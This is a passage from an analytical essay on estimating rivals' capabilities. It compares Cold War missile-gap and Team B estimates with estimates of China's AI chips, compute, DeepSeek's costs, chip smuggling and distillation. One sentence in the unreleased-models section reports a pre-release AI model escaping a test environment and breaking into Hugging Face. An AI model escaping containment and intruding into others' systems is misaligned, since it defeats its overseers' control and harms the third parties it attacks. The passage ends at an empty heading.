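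Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet missile force was much smaller than US intelligence agencies had estimated. In August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt, a CORONA spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the Soviet claim to a large missile force was a bluff. In June 1961 the agencies still put the current force at 50 to 100 launchers. On 21 September, after identifying two launch complexes in satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

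The Soviets had only four ICBMs. Their first, the SS-6, was enormous and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so they deployed very few and waited for a better model. The United States had 18 Atlas missiles in service in 1960, so the gap was in its favour.

| Date of estimate | Agency | Forecast | Later known number |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | Joint | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; about 100 Bears in service |
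| 1957 | Joint | 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960 | As above |
| December 1957 | Joint | 500 ICBMs by mid-1962 at the latest | 38 launchers |
| February 1960 | Joint | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | 4; 91 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 in mid-1961; 700 in mid-1963 | 4; 91 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150; 400 | 4; 91 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50; 200 | 4; 91 |
| September 1961 | Joint | 10–25 at that date; 75–125 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1961; 91 |
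| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 in mid-1961; about 250 in mid-1963 | 4; 91 |

The new evidence did not make every Soviet threat look smaller. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the text of the September estimate, also counts 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The agencies had expected that many launchers, but they now concluded that Moscow wanted more of these missiles than they had thought.

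### How "could build" became "will have"

The Fili calculation shows the effect of worst-case stacking, which means assuming the worst case on every question and reporting the result as an estimate. An analyst might assume batches of ten when the real number is five, two shifts when there is one, and two factories when there is one. If each assumption doubles the estimated output, the three together multiply it by eight, although none looks absurd alone.

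The resulting figure is a country's capacity, or what it could build if it put everything into one weapon. Readers often took such figures for predictions, and sometimes the estimators did too. In the foreword to the March 1956 estimate, they described a force that the Soviets "could acquire" and were likely to, but wrote that they could not be confident of the outcome. A page later, in the conclusions, they wrote that the Soviet Union "will have some 400" Bison bombers.

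The missile estimates had the same weakness. *Missile gap*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the August 1958 estimate that the Soviets had the "technical and industrial capability" to have 100 ICBMs in 1960. Defence secretary Neil McElroy told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority". In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. The new method was better, but the number had fallen just as the method changed, and Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the government had changed it.

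In June 1961, Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, suggested that the estimate state both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. The two figures can be far apart when evidence is thin. In an annex from that month, CIA (1961) explained that bomber estimates rested mainly on good production data, while missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about Soviet military thinking. Similarly, an estimate of how many chips a country could make does not establish how many advanced AI models it will train.

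### Did the services inflate the numbers for money?

The forecasts of August 1960 matched the interests of the agencies that made them. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The CIA had no weapons to buy, and its forecasts fell in between. The previous year's figures for mid-1961 in CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) follow the same order.

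But budgets can't explain why all the estimates were too high. The Army and Navy stood to gain from a low number, yet they forecast 50 launchers when there were four. The CIA, like the Air Force, had accepted the figure of 500 in 1957. All of them believed that the Soviets wanted a large force aimed at the United States, and this shared belief explains the common error better than budgets do. The Air Force justified its higher estimate by arguing that Moscow would not settle for deterrence and wanted military superiority.

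The Navy's lower figure may not have come from better analysis either. According to Kaplan, the Navy's intelligence chief had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb, because he doubted they had the ability.

The way some officers handled intelligence is stronger evidence of bias. George Keegan was an intelligence officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force. He had trained in a group that imagined frightening things the Russians might be doing and then looked for proof, and he told audiences that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Air Force also withheld a list of suspected launch sites until an interagency committee, headed by an Air Force colonel, asked for the evidence. A working group then examined about 95 locations and confirmed only the test range.

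Each service's interests probably influenced how it read the gaps in the evidence, but that doesn't show that officers knew their figures were false. Keegan, for example, seems to have believed his own briefings.

### Moscow wanted to look strong

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. CIA analysts studied his claims, and in a paper that June they accepted as fact that mass production had begun. In November Khrushchev said one factory had made more than 250 missiles in a year.

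Penkovskiy said the aim was to make Western governments plan as though the Soviet Union already had a tremendous force. The bluff worked in that respect, partly because Soviet secrecy hid how few missiles there were, but it also helped to provoke an American build-up. Bird and Bird write that the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the ICBM test and Sputnik.

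An assessor should not assume that a rival's boast is true, because a government that wants to deter its enemies gains from looking strong, much as a company gains from impressing customers. Nobody in Washington could check Khrushchev's claims the way testers later checked DeepSeek's self-reported scores.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

When CIA analysts pointed out that nobody had found any launch sites, others could reply that the U-2 flights had not covered every area. A failed search proves more when it covered more ground and when there should have been more sites to find.

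Let c be the share of possible locations that the photographs cover, and N the number of sites. If each site is equally likely to be anywhere, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − c)^N.

If photographs cover half the possible locations, the chance of missing all of 20 sites is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. With four sites, it is one in 16. Photographs of half the country that show no sites can therefore almost rule out a large programme, but they are only weak evidence against a small one.

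By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas and had found five confirmed or possible complexes. They assumed about eight launchers in each new complex, so 20 complexes would have held 160, close to the CIA's earlier forecast of 150 for that summer. If there had been 20 complexes, each with a 50% chance of being detected, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 2%.

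Concealment weakens the inference. Suppose that photo analysts recognise a site in a photographed area with probability d. The chance of seeing none becomes (1 − cd)^N:

| Chance of recognising a photographed site | Chance of seeing none of 20 sites, at half coverage |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 1 in 315 |
| 20% | 1 in 8 |

The formula still assumes that the sites are independent, and a careful rival would avoid that. If all 20 stood in one region, the chance of missing every one would be about one in two. One good disguise could also hide them all. If you think there is a 10% chance that the rival has one, the chance of seeing nothing is at least 10%, however many sites there are.

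The search area can be wrong too. Two of the five complexes were in places that no one had suspected.

Even so, analysts should not explain every failed search by concealment, because hiding a large force would leave its own traces. The missiles were so big that they had to travel by rail, and their sites resembled installations at the test ranges, so analysts knew where to look and what to look for. Roland Inlow, who worked on the problem at the CIA, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Anyone who claimed that the missiles were in monasteries needed to explain how they got there and who had built the launchers.

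### What corrected the estimates

The correction came from collecting new evidence on how many launchers stood ready outside the test range, which was the most important question. Data on tests and factories could not answer it. In February 1960 Inlow warned that even tripling the number of analysts would probably make little difference. The CIA then set up a task force of about 30 people, who spent six months re-examining the evidence and reported no breakthrough. CORONA settled the question, after a long series of failures that could easily have ended the programme.

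Recorded dissent also helped. The Army's footnotes recorded a simple calculation about bomber production and a warning about ignoring negative evidence, both of which proved right. But dissent helps only readers who see it, and after 1958 the analysts at RAND, then working mainly for the Air Force, received its estimates without the lower ones from the Army and Navy. To test their conclusions, the analysts assumed that the Soviets would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this was cautious because they did not know that the Army and Navy expected about 50.

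When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, Eisenhower asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. The aide reported that the agencies' bomber estimates had depended on a second Bison factory that never existed, and Eisenhower became more sceptical of the missile estimates.

Finally, most of the agencies were willing to change their minds. They replaced the June 1961 estimate after little more than three months, although that meant admitting a large error during the Berlin crisis. Their new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963 included the true figure of 91, though they underestimated Soviet missiles later in the decade. The Air Force lowered its figure only to about 250.

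## Estimating China's chips, computing power and unreleased models

Compute is the closest AI equivalent of a missile count. An estimate of it can't tell anyone how good a rival's hidden models are, but it limits how large a model the rival could train and how many people could use it. Analysts add up the chips a country has bought legally, smuggled in and made itself, and then calculate

usable compute = number of chips × performance per chip × utilisation.

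Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in real work. Analysts convert different types of chips into H100-equivalents so they can add them together. The H100 is a powerful Nvidia chip that the United States barred from export to China in October 2022.

| Input | What outsiders can observe | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Company accounts, officials' statements | How much goes to training and how much to serving users |
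| Smuggled chips | Indictments, sellers' listings, missing stock | How much smuggling nobody detects |
| Domestic production | Chips that engineers take apart, announced plans | Factory output, yield and memory supply |
| Performance per chip | Published specifications | Speed when thousands of chips work together |
| Utilisation | A few disclosed training runs | Utilisation everywhere else |
| Data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images | Which chips are inside and how many are running |
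| Compute rented abroad | Occasional government statements | The total |

Some observations are firm. In February 2026, two months after President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, a Commerce Department official told Congress that the company had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Satellite images need more interpretation. Suppose the substation and cooling equipment at a site suggest that it can use 100 megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site could hold about 70,000 of them. But the images can't show whether the racks are full, or whether they hold H100s or weaker chips.

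Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Those proportions imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In January 2025 investors sold technology shares after DeepSeek released R1, and news coverage centred on a claim that the company had built a leading model for under $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model underlying R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same processing speed but slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour), which comes to $5.576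 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times as much. Both figures could be right, because DeepSeek shares its servers with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two companies use the servers for trading and research as well as training.

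A fair comparison is between two training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million H100 GPU hours and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek used about an eleventh as many hours. That is a large gain in efficiency, but much smaller than people imagined when they compared $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend on hardware.

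Outsiders can also check whether 2.788 million hours is physically plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Over the reported hours, this works out to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is a sixth of the H800's rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. A result close to the rated speed would have suggested that DeepSeek was hiding chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar calculation and predicted 2.5 million hours. These checks make DeepSeek's number believable, but they can't replace an audit.

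DeepSeek's next cost figure was just as easy to misread, because it left out the base model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, September 2025) put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 in its supplementary material. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this came on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

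In written testimony to Congress in 2025, Gregory Allen said some commentators were wrong to conclude that developers no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Did DeepSeek have 50,000 restricted chips?

Alexandr Wang gave another explanation for DeepSeek's success, telling CNBC that the company had "about 50,000 H100s" and couldn't talk about them because of export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, replied "Obviously".

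Days later, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H100 and the weaker versions made for China. They believed that about 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s. The rest were apparently H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China, and some of those may have been ordered but not yet delivered. If this is right, Wang's total was accurate but he overstated the number of H100s fivefold.

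In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. Nvidia, which wanted looser controls, replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither gave a number. With the Nature article, DeepSeek admitted for the first time that it owned A100s, an older restricted chip, according to CTV News. But Patel and colleagues report that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions, so owning them was not evidence of smuggling. Nvidia records that a House committee obtained also describe work on R1 with H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

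The dispute then moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. In February 2026 an unnamed senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Virginia Business adds that the official expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of American chips and claim it had used Huawei's. Someone who predicts a denial can treat the denial as confirmation, so the claim needed a test that did not depend on what DeepSeek said.

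A model's published weights can contain evidence of the type of chip used to generate their starting values. Those values are random numbers whose pattern depends partly on how many parallel threads the chip used, and traces of the pattern can survive training. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported a search for the starting conditions that best reproduced these traces. Six Chinese models released since April matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. Unemployment Labs confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

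This is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells when it created the weights, but weaker evidence that it trained the model on them. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the traces don't show where the training happened, who owned the chips or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad legally. The US government says Moonshot AI both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

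| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| V3's final training took 2.788 million GPU hours | Plausible on independent calculations, but unaudited |
| DeepSeek developed V3 for $5.6 million in total | Refuted by DeepSeek's own list of exclusions |
| DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s | Unconfirmed; the most detailed outside estimate was 10,000 |
| DeepSeek owned A100s | Confirmed, but High-Flyer bought 10,000 before the controls |
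| DeepSeek used Blackwells for V4 | Supported by the weights; location, ownership and legality open |

### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Outside estimates were far higher.

| Source and date | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
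| Commerce Department, June 2025 | at most 200,000 | no figure |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | no figure |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | about 300,000, one model only | 600,000, one model only |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The SemiAnalysis figure appears in The Decoder, and the Bloomberg figures appear in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at four times Commerce's ceiling. This estimate agrees with SemiAnalysis's but isn't fully independent of it, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data elsewhere in its model.

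Commerce and the outside analysts may have counted different things. Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A figure for what Chinese factories could make would leave those out, so it would be defensible as a measure of Chinese manufacturing but would badly understate how many chips Chinese companies could buy. A low number also suited an official whose job was to enforce the controls.

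Bloomberg's figures cover only the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025. Each 910C contains two dies, so anyone who confuses dies with chips will count twice as many chips as Huawei made. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend models in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million finished chips implies about 3 million dies, so Bloomberg's 2025 report now looks too low as well.

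The 2026 total is still an estimate based on assumptions about parts. Epoch AI breaks it down into 750,000 chips that use slower memory, 430,000 older chips made mainly with stockpiled foreign memory, 240,000 that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 that use smuggled memory. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. In 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's new dies, would stop being the bottleneck, and Epoch AI now also finds that memory is the tighter limit.

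Yield, the share of dies that work, is another assumption. If defects fall at random, the yield is

e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 51% of the 910C's dies (about 665 square millimetres each) would work. With 0.2, only 26% would. Outsiders who disagree about one unpublished number can therefore differ by a factor of two on how many chips the same factory makes. Huawei cut the dies in its newer Ascend 950 to about 400 square millimetres, for which the two yields would be 67% and 45%.

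JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, according to Tom's Hardware, so wafers started after April 2026 mostly count towards 2027 output.

An accurate chip count can be a misleading measure of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but those chips to provide less than 4% as much computing power because Nvidia's are much faster. A report could therefore accurately put Huawei's output at about 25% or less than 4% of Nvidia's, depending on the measure it used. The 4% figure also ignores utilisation, and Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia when Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete a training run.

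Commerce probably understated the number of chips available from Huawei, perhaps by a factor of four, but its broader message that Huawei was far behind Nvidia has held up.

### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that supports export controls. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers drew on press reports of large orders and found 132 online listings for restricted chips. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total.

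CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired that year. That range is too wide to support a confident headline. CNAS stated the uncertainty openly and asked the government to collect better evidence.

Epoch AI's 2026 report gives a median estimate of 169,000 chips for 2024, with a 90% range of 66,000 to 440,000. CNAS's median has therefore held up so far, although Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method and may have repeated its mistakes.

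Known cases of suspected chip diversion to China add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up about 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Most of the allegations had not gone to trial when Epoch AI published these figures, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) has since added evidence that restricted buyers obtain such chips, but not evidence of the national total.

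Nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the known cases were real, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 375,000 H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million. Epoch AI's published range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is lower at both ends because Epoch AI discounts doubtful allegations and averages the result with a separate estimate based on sellers inside China.

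An earlier forecast of chip smuggling seems to have been too low. CNAS (2023) suggested that in the best case for smugglers, about 4% of the world's AI chips might reach China illegally in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000 smuggled chips, about 6% of the number Nvidia sold. The share of all AI chips would be smaller, since other companies make them too, but the outcome looks closer to CNAS's extreme case than to the middle of its range.

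### Worst-case stacking in numbers

All these estimates multiply uncertain quantities, which makes them vulnerable to worst-case stacking. Suppose an analyst's best guess is that a rival has 1 million H100-equivalents in use. The analyst gets that figure by multiplying the number of chips, their performance and the share in use, and each could be half or twice what the analyst thinks.

Multiplying the three low values gives 125,000, and multiplying the three high values gives 8 million, which is 64 times as large. This range is much too wide, because three independent errors will rarely all be extreme in the same direction.

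Because the factors multiply, the errors should be combined on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. Each factor has an error of ln 2, or 0.693, in either direction. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.693² + 0.693² + 0.693²) = 0.693 × √3 ≈ 1.20, and e^1.20 ≈ 3.3.

The combined range is therefore about 300,000 to 3.3 million, an 11-fold spread found by dividing and multiplying 1 million by 3.3. If each original range had a 90% chance of containing its true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range also has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The chance that the true figure exceeds 8 million is then about 1 in 450.

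The calculation fails if the errors share a cause. For example, if an analyst relies on the same exaggerating informant for all three estimates, all three will be too high.

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Spread from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| None | 11-fold |
| 0.5 | 30-fold |
| Complete | 64-fold |

In its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI split 2025 into three periods and gave them a shared source of error, because treating them as independent would have made the year's total look more certain than it was.

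The same report shows how much stacking could distort a real estimate. For 2024, it assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million, a 232-fold spread. The top of Epoch AI's final range for that year, which also uses evidence from outside China, is less than seven times the bottom. A hawk who quoted the 1.8 million figure would be misusing the report, as would an opponent of export controls who quoted the 8,000.

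### Does distillation explain China's progress?

If China has about 9% of the world's AI compute, as chip estimates suggest, it is surprising that its best models trail by only months. One explanation is that Chinese companies save compute by distilling American models.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported that November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

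The officials on each side were partly answering different questions. Distillation is a standard technique that companies often use on their own models. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had distilled one of its R1 models into V3, so the word "distillation" alone is not evidence of copying from Americans. The American complaint is about unauthorised use of other companies' models. DeepSeek has said that any use of OpenAI's outputs in its training data was inadvertent, according to the newsletter *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal*.

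Distillation could also be widespread without explaining much of Chinese developers' progress. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes it as a way for them to progress at "an otherwise impossible speed and scale". Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepts that Chinese companies could extract American models' reasoning at scale, but doesn't think it is the major factor. GLM-5.3 improved mainly through more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. Copied answers don't supply those tasks or the systems for running them. Lambert notes that American data firms now sell such tasks to Chinese developers, which would help them keep up without any distillation.

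Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra blames distillation for much of China's progress, but he also told Stanford FSI that it "keeps you behind" the frontier. Distillation is therefore a poor explanation for GLM-5.3 beating the leading public American models on some tests, though it is still a reasonable one for how a developer reaches most of the frontier's abilities cheaply.

The best evidence of how much distillation helps would come from comparing two copies of the same base model, one trained with outputs from American models and one without. Chinese developers are well placed to run this comparison but have little reason to publish it. Until someone publishes one, an assessor can say that distillation has probably helped, but should not estimate how many months it saved. Crediting distillation with all of China's progress would also understate the contribution of Chinese researchers and lead people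 to expect that blocking it would stop that progress.

### What can be inferred about unreleased models

Companies sometimes reveal that an unreleased model exists. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a pre-release model was involved when its systems escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic told the public about Mythos while still holding it back. Lambert considers it "very, very likely" that both companies have far better models in-house than Z.ai and Moonshot AI do.

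There is less evidence for China. Z.ai normally seems to release models quickly, but it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first because of the model's hacking abilities. Chhabra expects Beijing to become more worried about what Chinese companies release as models grow more capable. If Chinese companies start holding models back for longer, tests of public models will make China look further behind than it is.

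Compute estimates can show whether a secret project is feasible. Suppose China trained one model on 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. That would take 240 million GPU hours, 86 times what DeepSeek-V3 took, but only about 5% of China's estimated compute. So the chip count doesn't rule out a large secret model.

A secret AI project would tie up chips that companies could otherwise use to serve customers, and Chhabra said that Z.ai and Moonshot AI were already having trouble meeting demand. The project would also need a great deal of electricity, fast connections between the chips and hundreds of people who could keep the secret. As with hidden missile sites, someone who claims that the project exists should be able to say what traces it would leave and why nobody has seen them.

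The true gap between the countries' best models is

public lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release.

Only the lag between publicly released models is measured. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by 3 to 8 months on that measure, and that American companies hold models for 1 to 6 months before release and Chinese companies for 0 to 6. The most extreme combinations of these figures range from a Chinese lead of 2 months to an American lead of 14. Treating the errors as independent narrows the range to an American lead of about 1 to 11 months.

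But the range for Chinese delays is a guess. If it were 0 to 12 months, the combined result would run from a Chinese lead of 4 months to an American lead of 10. Whether the estimate allows for a secret Chinese lead therefore depends on the input with the least evidence, and better tests of released models would not change that.

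## Judging what a rival intends and can put to use

Even a complete count of China's chips and models would not show how Beijing intends to use them. Capabilities leave physical traces and change slowly, because factories and data centres take years to build, but an intention may exist only in the minds of a few leaders, who can hide it or change it quickly. Sometimes there is no intention to find, because a government can build up an industry or an army before deciding what to use it for.

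The same conduct also often fits several intentions. A government that digs bomb shelters may be planning a war, or may fear that another country is. An analyst with a fixed theory of a rival's aims can therefore fit almost any action to it. One who assumes hostility can read new missiles as preparation for an attack and a treaty as a trick to lower others' guard, while one who assumes peaceful aims can read the same missiles as defensive. As with testimony, even an alarming action is evidence for one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory.

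### How the Team B exercise came about

Every year the American intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of the Soviet forces that could fight a nuclear war against the United States. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent private citizens, thought these estimates understated the threat. In August its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would study the same secret data as the agencies. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off. His successor, the future president George Bush, agreed, and by June 1976 he and the board had settled the rules.

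This account comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). In *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (1993), Cahn adds that Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party in the 1976 election, and calls the experiment a concession to that challenge. Cahn had been an arms-control official under Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter.

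Three panels of outsiders took part, one each on Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the objectives panel. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, an arms-control expert; Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official; and a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The government analysts writing that year's estimate became "Team A".

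Accounts differ on who picked the outsiders. The Senate committee found that members of the advisory board took an active part, but Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, insists that the CIA ran the search. He chose two people from a list the agency gave him and proposed nine more, of whom it rejected two. Either way, nobody was looking for a range of opinion. The team's declassified report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes its members as analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to find out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed, and no panel was assigned to find out whether those aims were less ambitious.

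The team had twelve weeks. On 5 November 1976 it met Team A at CIA headquarters, where, by Pipes's account, one question left Team A's first speaker speechless. The agency had sent young analysts to argue with generals, senior officials and professors, which the Senate committee later criticised as a needless mismatch. Details reached the press before the work was finished, and on 26 December The New York Times put the story on its front page.

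### What Team B concluded

Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. Most American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the agencies assumed that Soviet leaders did too and wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. Team B blamed this on a preference for "hard" data, such as satellite photographs, over "soft" data, such as Soviet military writings. It argued that the soft data showed that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, that they sought superiority in every branch of arms, and that their final goal was "global Soviet hegemony". Team B thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

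The charge of mirror-imaging had substance, but Team B's own theory allowed little to count as evidence against it. Team B attributed the Soviet Union's frequent caution towards the United States to a realistic view of the balance of power, and expected that caution to fade as the balance shifted in Moscow's favour. It described détente, the relaxation of tension between the two countries, as a strategy for weakening the West. When Moscow signed a treaty limiting missile defences, the agencies thought it had lost some faith in them. Team B replied that signing could equally show how highly Moscow rated the American defences.

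Team B's use of physical evidence had the same weakness. American intelligence had identified more than 700 command posts and similar sites that the Soviet Union had strengthened against nuclear attack. Team B called the programme clear evidence that Moscow wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war. But a government that feared an American attack and wanted its orders to get through afterwards would also have strengthened these sites.

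The debate over the Backfire bomber shows how Team B handled evidence against its view. The question was whether the Soviets meant to use the bomber against the United States or only against Europe, China and ships at sea. Team B fairly listed the evidence for shorter missions: Moscow had few tanker aircraft, crews had practised little refuelling, and the flights seen so far were short. It then argued that the tankers might come later, and that the Soviets would build more Backfires than they needed for Europe and China, which meant using a forecast of production to support a forecast of how the bomber would be used.

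### The submarine detector that nobody could find

American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to attack, because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines by means other than sound, such as their magnetism or wakes. American intelligence agencies judged in 1975 that this work had little chance of succeeding within ten years.

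Team B thought such a large effort should have produced something. It found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that the Americans had missed.

Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with this step. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% probability to a secret system. If there is no system, the chance of seeing nothing is 100%. If there is one, the chance of seeing nothing depends on how well the Soviets can hide it:

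| Chance of seeing nothing if the system exists | Probability that it exists, after seeing nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 100% | 20% |

Finding no evidence can lower the probability or, if the concealment is perfect, leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it. The heavy spending was a fair reason to start above 20%, but the missing evidence could then only lower that figure. A simpler explanation for years of spending without a result was that the problem was very hard.

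Team B argued more convincingly in the same chapter that a firm negative forecast for ten years was overconfident, because the agencies understood much of the Soviet research poorly. It proposed a full review by scientists with no stake in the answer. That was good advice, although the forecast turned out to be right. Cahn reports that a later study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found no such detection technology even on the horizon.

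### How the forecasts turned out

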